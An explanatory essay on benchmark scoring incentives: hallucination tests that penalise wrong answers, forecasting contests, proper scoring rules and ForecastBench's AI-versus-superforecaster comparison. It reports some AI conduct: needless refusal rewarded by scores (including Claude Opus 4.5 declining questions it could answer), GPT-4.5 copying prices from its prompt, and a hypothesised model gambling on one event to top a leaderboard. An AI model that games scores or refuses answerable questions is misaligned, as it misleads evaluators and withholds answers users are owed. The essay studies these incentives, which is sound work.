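Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested models on 62,411 made-up terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". They built these by recombining parts of real ones, and removed any that appeared in a text corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Any answer that treats one of them as real counts as a hallucination, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer to each question.

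The full test covered six open models. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73.3% of its responses, Mistral 7B in 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B in 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. On average, the six models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed, but 33.4% when asked what it meant. On a smaller set of made-up terms, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 3% and 35%. The model could often recognise that a term was made up, but often failed to when the question assumed the term was real.

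Qwen 3 generally improved as its size rose from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version did worse than the 14-billion one on every kind of question in the smaller sets. Someone who takes high accuracy as a sign of honesty could therefore choose the wrong model.

Made-up terms are useful partly because models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. Abstention on made-up concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and 0.322 with abstention on common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. This fits the theory that models hallucinate most about facts that were rare in their training data, but it doesn't test the bound for facts that appeared exactly once.

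One weakness of the test is that a term could exist without appearing in the collection, which also contains no text from after 2023. Responses counted as abstentions can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found false claims about related things in 17%. They also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained correctly because the search found nothing, though this helps less with rare terms that return a few results.

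### How AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore L = 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions without a right answer on which the model gave a wrong one. If a is the accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, then

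net score = a − h(1 − a).

When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which gives net scores of about 0 and −10. Only three of the leading models scored above 0. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led because they gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high mainly because they got more right.

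Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones using the formula above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
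| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

The order depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer cost less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would come first.

Newer models still guess often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy alone, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

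Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. Choosing which questions to remove is another implicit way of weighting them. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy and usually its net score, but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because correct answers aren't counted in that rate.

The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, made up of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. With this combination, a model's index score can fall slightly when it learns a new answer and makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. If it then learns the answer to one of those 10, the extra accuracy adds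 0.10 points to the index, but the hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11.

This happens because the weight of each wrong answer depends on how many other questions the model got right. Considering only these two parts of the index, one more guess pays if its chance of being right is above

1/(3 − 2a − h).

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the threshold is about 58%. For the model in the example, it is above 100%, so answering doesn't help its score even when it is certain. The rest of the index encourages guessing. For instance, HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 10% of the weight and gives credit only for right answers. A model that couldn't tell HLE-Diamond questions from AA-Omniscience questions would have more reason to guess.

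### Needless refusal

A score that penalises wrong answers can make a useless model look good. A program that always says "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0 on AA-Omniscience. In November 2025, a score of 0 would have matched or beaten all but three of the leading models. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters.

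A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate honestly, by abstaining when it can't answer. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know," while one with a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. But the hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether a model abstains only when it is likely to be wrong or refuses every question.

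PhantomBench would have the same weakness if all the questions were about made-up concepts, so Jung and Gonen also asked models about common real ones. Most models abstained far more often on the made-up concepts. But the three that abstained most on those, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent honesty may be general caution. Some of the refusals on real concepts were justified, because the question was about a date or place that the concept doesn't have.

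Even well-judged caution loses some right answers. In the case study by Kalai and colleagues, the consistency check removed 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones per 100 questions from GPT-5, and 10 right answers and about 19 wrong ones from Gemini 3 Pro. The check therefore improves GPT-5's score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point, but improves Gemini 3 Pro's only if the penalty is more than about half a point.

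Telling a model to guess gives a rough check on whether its refusals were needless. GPT-5-mini was right on about 9% of the extra questions it then answered, so abstaining on them was better if a wrong answer lost more than about a tenth of a point. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% under the same instruction, so on at least 9 of every 100 questions it had refused when its guess would have been right. Whether its refusals were needless depends on how many wrong answers the guessing added.

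## What changes when forecasters pick questions or compete for rank?

People on forecasting websites can choose which questions to answer, as a language model does when it outputs "I don't know". Many of them also care more about their rank than their score. Competing for rank can reward dishonest forecasts, but letting forecasters choose questions does not.

### Skipping hard questions

Suppose a website averages each forecaster's Brier scores over the questions they answer. The site has ten easy questions, about events with a 90% chance of happening, and ten hard ones, about events with a 60% chance. Forecaster A answers all twenty and gives the correct probability each time. Forecaster B answers only the easy ones and is always off by 10 percentage points. Their expected scores are as follows.

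| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| Forecaster B | 0.10 | skipped | 0.10 |

A is better than B on both kinds of question but has a much worse average. A could get 0.09 by skipping the hard questions too, even though nobody could do better on them than A does.

Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions a forecaster should skip to improve their average score. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − q) on an event with probability q. Someone with an average penalty of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. Any forecast between 40% and 60% would make their average worse whether or not the event happens, because the penalty would be above 0.16 either way.

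Skipping a question gives it a weight of zero. The forecaster does this before knowing the outcome, so the honest forecast is still the best one on the remaining questions. But the public gets fewer forecasts on uncertain events, where it probably needs them most, and forecasters' averages no longer cover the same questions.

### Scoring skipped questions

An organiser can require everyone to answer every question, which is practical for AI models but not for volunteers. The organiser can instead fill in a default forecast for each skipped question, such as 50% or the crowd's median. If the default is d and the forecaster believes the probability is q, answering honestly improves their expected Brier score by (d − q)². This is never negative, so skipping cannot improve their expected score.

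The choice of default affects which questions are worth answering. The table shows how much a forecaster who knows the true chances and has an average of 0.16 expects to gain by answering a question instead of skipping it. In the first column of figures, the gain is the forecaster's current average minus the question's expected penalty.

| Question | No default | 50% default | Crowd default |
|---|---|---|---|
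| True chance 95%, crowd at 95% | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0 |
| True chance 60%, crowd at 60% | −0.08 | +0.01 | 0 |
| True chance 60%, crowd at 80% | −0.08 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

The forecaster can tell the public something new only on the third question, and only the crowd default gives them a good reason to answer it. The 50% default mostly rewards people for repeating what everyone knows. According to Sempere and Lawsen, a drawback of the crowd default is that it doesn't reward whoever forecasts first.

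Subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's and adding up the differences has the same effect as the crowd default. Averaging the differences over answered questions again gives forecasters a reason to skip some questions. If the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Answering would worsen the average of anyone who usually beats the crowd by more.

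Metaculus uses a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. A skipped question counts as 0. Tournaments add up the Peer scores, so forecasters raise their expected total by answering any question on which they expect to beat the others' average score.

Copying the crowd can be an easy way to earn a positive Peer score, because the average of several forecasts usually scores better than the forecasts do on average. Suppose two people say 40% and 80%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the question copies their average, 60%. The newcomer's Peer score is about +6 if the event happens and +14 if it doesn't. To discourage copying, Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a tournament question. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that under the site's older points system, someone who copied the crowd on every question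 could reach the top 100 within a few months. They add that copied forecasts make the crowd slower to respond to news, because people who copy rarely update.

Comparing forecasters with each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so sharing information that helps rivals lowers a forecaster's own score. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about starting to comment less for this reason. In the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, so few people explained their forecasts that the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant.

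### Weighting by participation

Forecasters can also choose when to take part. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and related sites multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score on a question by their participation rate, the share of the time the question was open that they had a forecast standing. On its own, this would reward absence, since someone present for a tenth of the time would get a tenth of the penalty. If the site first subtracts the crowd's score, a missed day counts as a tie with the crowd.

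The open period ended when the question resolved, so this score had the flaw described earlier for questions that can close early. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and can't happen later. A forecaster reports x in the first half and, if nothing happens, 0% in the second. The expected score is

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4 × ½x².

The honest forecast of 60% scores 0.168, while a forecast of 75% scores 0.150, the best possible. Sempere and Lawsen call this a 12% improvement, which is relative to 0.150. Relative to the honest score of 0.168, it is 11%. Under the ordinary Brier score, raising the forecast from 60% to 75% would worsen the score from 0.24 to 0.2625.

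The flaw affected research as well as leaderboards. The Good Judgment Project combined many people's forecasts and moved the result towards 0% or 100%, a shift this score can reward. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem during the original US government tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. The Project's forecasts were reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's, so Sempere and Lawsen doubt that a gain of 10% or 20% from the flaw would have changed the winner.

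### A prize for first place

Even a score with fixed weights can reward dishonesty if the forecaster wants to win a prize. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that a weather forecaster's bonus should be proportional to their score, because if the bonus depends on passing a threshold, an honest forecast may no longer give the best expected bonus. A prize for first place can create the same problem, since the other competitors' scores set the threshold.

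*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question, about an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is perfect. If she says 0% or 100%, she has a 50% chance of winning.

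Adding questions makes the best forecaster more likely to rank first, but it can take hundreds of them. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives an example with 100 questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always gets a total Brier score of 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Against 20 such rivals, the perfect forecaster comes first, or ties for first, only about 5% of the time. This rises to about 66% with 400 questions and about 99% with 1,000.

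Aldous also simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions with a range of probabilities. The contestants' typical errors ran from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same scores, while some of the many less accurate ones got lucky. The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which exaggerates the effect if real forecasters tend to make the same mistakes.

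Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster who was willing to distort forecasts to win a prize, in a contest with 30 rivals and five questions about quantities. Honest forecasts gave a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, and distorting two of them raised it to 17.3%. The gain from distorting one forecast became much smaller once the contest had about ten questions. But in another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 contestants, skilled forecasters who made five of their forecasts too narrow reached the top five about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a perfect honest forecaster.

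Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball on the data-science site Kaggle, modelled what the other competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five (quoted in Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). Frongillo and colleagues count 2,278 events in this contest, one for every possible pairing of the 68 teams. But the knockout tournament had only 67 games, so luck had far more influence than that number suggests.

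How a forecaster should distort forecasts to win also depends on the standings. MacKay describes a football forecasting tournament in a university mathematics department. People in second or third place near the end have a reason to gamble, but MacKay was leading, and so made the calculated forecasts more cautious before submitting them. The adjusted forecasts turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been submitting all along. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match so that people can't react to the standings, but Alice would still have a reason to exaggerate, even before anything has happened.

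### One bet behind many questions

Adding questions doesn't remove the incentive to gamble if they all depend on the same event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI model in September 2024 answering questions about US politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest model estimates each probability under both results and averages them. To top the benchmark, a model should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

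Their simplified version replaces the election with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each event in the benchmark has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. The table gives the expected log score per question, where higher is better.

| Forecast on every question | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
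| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but finishes second either way, and extra questions only make this more certain. The log score still rewards honesty here, so the incentive to gamble comes from the prize for coming first.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble like this, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a benchmark can reward luck even if they don't. If a developer tests many models and keeps the one with the best score, that model may simply have leaned towards the candidate who won an election. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models over several separate periods. The models also have to make their forecasts on a different date for each period, or the same election could decide the result every time.

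### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty the only best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the other entries are fixed. A report can then win whatever the outcome, only after a Yes, only after a No, or never. Since there are only four possibilities, at least two of any five different reports win in exactly the same cases. Someone who believes one of those two probabilities can report the other without reducing their chance of winning. The same argument applies with more questions, because the number of possibilities grows but stays finite, while there are infinitely many possible reports.

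Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. Let Rᵢ be one minus forecaster i's Brier score, so that higher is better. With n forecasters and one question, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average R of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so each maximises their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which they do by forecasting honestly. In the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie, an honest Alice now wins 39% of the time and each of the others about 31%. If she says 100%, her chance falls to 30%.

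The lottery has to subtract the others' average score instead of dividing by the total score. The total can depend on the outcome, so dividing by it would make the weight depend on the outcome too, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes the probability is 50% and a rival reports 100%. If the organiser divides by the total, the forecaster can raise their chance of winning from 71% to 74% by reporting 80% instead of 50%.

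The drawback is that luck plays a large part in a single lottery. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. With several questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty also remains the best strategy if forecasters believe the questions are independent.

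This can take a huge number of questions. Frongillo and colleagues define a forecaster's error as the average squared gap between their probabilities and the true ones. Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure that the winner, out of 100 forecasters, has an error within 0.1 of the lowest. If everyone were honest, their formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 questions when the best score wins, but with about 440,000 under the lotteries. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the number needed still grows faster with the size of the field under the lotteries. With n forecasters, it grows roughly in proportion to n log n under the lotteries and to log n when the best score wins, so going from 100 to 10,000 forecasters multiplies it by about 200 under the lotteries but only doubles it when the best score wins.

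Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that requires only approximate honesty. The organiser still draws a winner at random, but each forecaster's chance is proportional to e^(ηS), where S is their total score. A small η makes the chances change gradually with the score, so forecasters do best by reporting close to what they believe. The number of questions needed then grows only with log n, as in the ordinary contest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) later extended the guarantee to questions that are strongly correlated in blocks. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the block size, so a contest with blocks of ten needs 100 times as many questions as one with independent questions.

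A lottery also can't stop people from wanting the highest score for its own sake. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a reputation as the best forecaster may be worth more than the prize, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous.

### Metaculus's squared prize

Metaculus divides the prize money among many forecasters. It multiplies each forecaster's Peer scores by the question weights, adds them up, and squares the total. Each share of the prize is proportional to this square, but anyone with a negative total gets nothing. A forecaster with twice another's total therefore gets four times the money, which encourages people to answer every question and to start early. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

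Squaring makes an extra point more valuable to someone who ends with a high total, so a question counts for more if it resolves in the forecaster's favour. If one forecaster's choices barely affect the sum of everyone's squares, the best report on the last question multiplies the honest odds by

(final total if Yes) / (final total if No).

Suppose a forecaster believes 70% and everyone else says 50%.

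| Total before the last question | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.9%, the highest the site allows |

Someone who averages +10 per question has a total score of 1,000 after 100 questions. At that point, reporting 72% instead of 70% raises the expected prize by less than 0.02%, so Metaculus's description is fair for successful forecasters in long tournaments. It is less accurate for people with totals near zero, who have no prize money to lose and could win some by gambling.

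Until March 2024, the site used the exponential of the score instead of the square. Under an exponential rule, the same calculation gives a distortion that doesn't depend on the total, so it wouldn't fade over a long tournament.

The independence condition matters too. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions that depend on the hidden coin, and the crowd says 50% on all of them. An honest forecaster also says 50%, scores 0 and wins nothing. Someone who says 2/3 throughout ends with about +570 or −1,740, depending on the coin. This gamble loses points on average, but a negative total costs no money, so the gambler expects a bigger prize than the honest forecaster. Metaculus reduces this incentive by giving correlated questions less weight. If each of the 100 questions had a weight of 1/100, the totals would be about +6 and −17.

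### The Brier Index

A reward can also become improper when someone only wants to make a score easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with human forecasters and adjusts its scores for difficulty. The index is

(1 − √average Brier score) × 100%.

On the index, perfect foresight gets 100%, and saying 50% every time gets 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score does. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the mistake, and Kučinskas and colleagues corrected it in an addendum in March 2026.

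With one question, the square root turns (p − y)² into |p − y|, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. This is the linear rule from the first section, under which the best report is 0% or 100%. With more questions, the average Brier score varies less by chance, so the square root is closer to a straight line over the range of likely scores. For independent events that each have a 70% chance, the reports that give the best expected index are as follows.

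| Number of questions | Best report on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |

ForecastBench tests each model on hundreds of questions, so a developer who wants a high index has almost no reason to make the model exaggerate its forecasts, unless many of the questions depend on the same event. The correction also left the ranking unchanged, because the site takes the square root only after averaging. If it took the square root of each question's score first, the average would reward extreme forecasts no matter how many questions there were, and the ranking could change.

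A developer who wants first place has a different incentive. The index and the average Brier score rank models in the same order, so a gamble that improves a model's chance of coming first under one improves it equally under the other.

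## How much does weighting decide whether AI matches superforecasters?

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI models with superforecasters on two kinds of question. In April 2026, one AI model ranked above the superforecasters on one kind, but the superforecasters led every AI model by a wide margin on the other, so whether AI had caught up depended on how much each kind counted. By July, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on both. The weights now matter less to whether AI matches superforecasters, but they still affect how certain that conclusion is and what a model would learn from trying to score well.

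### Two halves with equal weight

ForecastBench asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates 250 "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other 250 are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples of both, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a given 30-day period, and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main leaderboard, entrants can see the platform's probability for each market question. Most writers on ForecastBench call this the market price, although not every platform uses money.

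The organisers average the scores on market questions and dataset questions separately, then take the mean of the two averages. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) counts 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026. Each group has half the weight, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

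The weighting visibly changes the score. In early ForecastBench (2025) results, presented at a conference, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 on 422 dataset questions and 0.074 on 76 market questions. Their overall score was 0.096 with the two sets weighted equally, but it would have been 0.111 if every question had counted equally.

In April 2026 the weights also affected the ranking, because the superforecasters and the AI models had different strengths. On market questions, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index and the best AI scored 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. With market and dataset questions each counting for half the overall score, that AI would have needed a Brier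 score lead of 0.020 on dataset questions to tie. If each of the superforecasters' resolved questions had counted equally, a lead of 0.002 would have been enough.

ForecastBench also publishes a preliminary leaderboard that leaves out market questions, in effect giving them zero weight. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, and some commentators concluded that AI had caught up. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one of the four was still ahead, and the superforecasters remained first on the main leaderboard.

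The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that market questions matter because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions mostly require looking up data and working out base rates, which suits language models. Market questions also resolve more slowly, so they would make up only a tenth of the superforecasters' score if every question counted equally. Giving each type half the score is a reasonable response, but it makes the result depend heavily on the outcomes of 57 market questions.

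### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Recent AI models have not answered the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, so a plain average would reflect differences between the questions more than differences between the forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance to differences in question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The 0.5% figure is imprecise because the comparison included only seven models, but the question clearly matters far more than the model.

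ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats forecaster f's score on question i as

score = αf + γᵢ + error,

where αf measures how badly the forecaster does in general and γᵢ measures how difficult the question is. A computer finds the values that fit all the scores best.

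Suppose forecaster X scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.10 on question 2, while forecaster Y scores 0.14 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. Their plain averages are 0.075 and 0.22, a gap of 0.145. On the only question they share, Y is 0.04 worse, so the model attributes 0.04 of the gap to Y and the rest to question 3 being harder than question 1. Even if X and Y shared no questions, they could be compared if each shared some with a third forecaster. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters are linked only through intermediate models. An error in any link affects the final comparison.

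For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 80% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64, and a forecaster who said 70% gets an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the price. Under this adjustment, forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

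The institute tested the adjustment in a methodology note by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger. They simulated forecasters of known skill who answered different questions, then checked how well several scores recovered the true ranking. Dominus reports rank correlations with the true ranking of 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for a Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. In some of the simulated question sets, market difficulty was an unusually good or bad guide to how hard the forecasters found the questions. This is good evidence for adjusting, though a simulation can't show whether real forecasters' strengths vary with difficulty in the way the researchers assumed.

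The adjustment matters only because forecasters answer different questions. If everyone answers the same ones, subtracting the price's score lowers every average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, confirmed this in 25 ForecastBench rounds. An adjusted score shows whether a forecaster beat the price, but it gives no extra credit for thinking independently of it.

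### Likely parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for up-to-date information, generates forecasts with several models, and uses another model to combine them. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for two xAI systems were 0.16 and 0.15, and for one from Google DeepMind 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May.

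This was earlier than the institute had expected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores and projected parity in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues projected parity in March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index. Their two dates differ because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

The institute cautioned that the comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable over time, and that more resolved questions could change the results. It also said that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence favours parity over an AI lead.

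A p-value of 0.14 also doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference. The superforecasters have only 57 market questions, and Dominus gives their adjusted score on them as −0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Market questions have half the weight, so luck on them alone could plausibly move the overall score by about 0.008 in either direction, which is about half of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the best AI in March.

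Giving an AI the same questions as the superforecasters avoids the extrapolation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with the July 2024 set and reported that its system was indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But many of the outcomes were known by then, so the result is only as reliable as the measures that kept the system from finding them. Paleka and colleagues consider such leaks one of the main problems in testing AI forecasters on past events.

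### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied about a week later in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but several of its objections are about checkable facts.

Its main criticism is that AI systems keep improving while the superforecasters' results date from 2024. Old forecasts aren't necessarily a problem if the difficulty adjustment works, but on market questions the adjustment compares the superforecasters with prices from 2024 and recent AI systems with prices from 2025 and 2026. This is unfair to the recent AI systems if prices have become more accurate, because they are then harder to beat by a given amount, and unfair to the superforecasters if prices have become less accurate.

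Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, with many questions, little time and few chances to update. About eight forecast each question, whereas even a small Good Judgment project uses at least 16, who discuss and revise their forecasts. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a well-organised team could do. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the group's typical member. This complaint applies less to the July result, because Cassi's system combines several models.

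A third objection, from Good Judgment, is that some market questions closely resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If, say, a third of the market questions are like this, questions that need judgement about unusual events have only a third of the total weight instead of half. The sources and templates of the dataset questions are also public now, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters could not. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters surveyed thought the benchmark's design made an early AI win more likely for reasons that had little to do with forecasting ability.

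Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and superforecasters did better. Before the cut in September 2025, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market's forecast was a little over 90%, and the AI's had been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but they gained little, because a forecast of 92% has a Brier penalty of only 0.0064 when the event happens. The test also covers few decisions, since it began in November 2024 and the US central bank schedules only eight a year.

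### The standing in late 2026

New forecasts would best answer the complaint about old ones. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The blogger Scott Alexander talked with people at the institute before publishing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November (Alexander, 2026), but he still relied on the July announcement for ForecastBench. He concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

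The Metaculus FutureEval tournament offers a fresher comparison because humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935).

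| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. These results don't depend on a difficulty adjustment or on how dataset questions are weighted against market questions, so they provide independent support for rough parity. However, they cover only short-term questions, and the professionals are not the same people as ForecastBench's superforecasters.

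### What copying the price earns

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that AI systems may get good scores on market questions by copying the price. At least one model, GPT-4.5, did. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point on the rest. This put it first among the AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

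Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying every price. Entrants see a price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions, this older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the price on the due date, which ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty. Copying the older price therefore gives an adjusted score of +0.0076, or 70.93 on the Brier Index as it stood in August 2026.

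| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute runs its own models with and without the price on identical questions, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the price. Those models would have scored even higher by just repeating the price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than someone who copied the price from the prompt.

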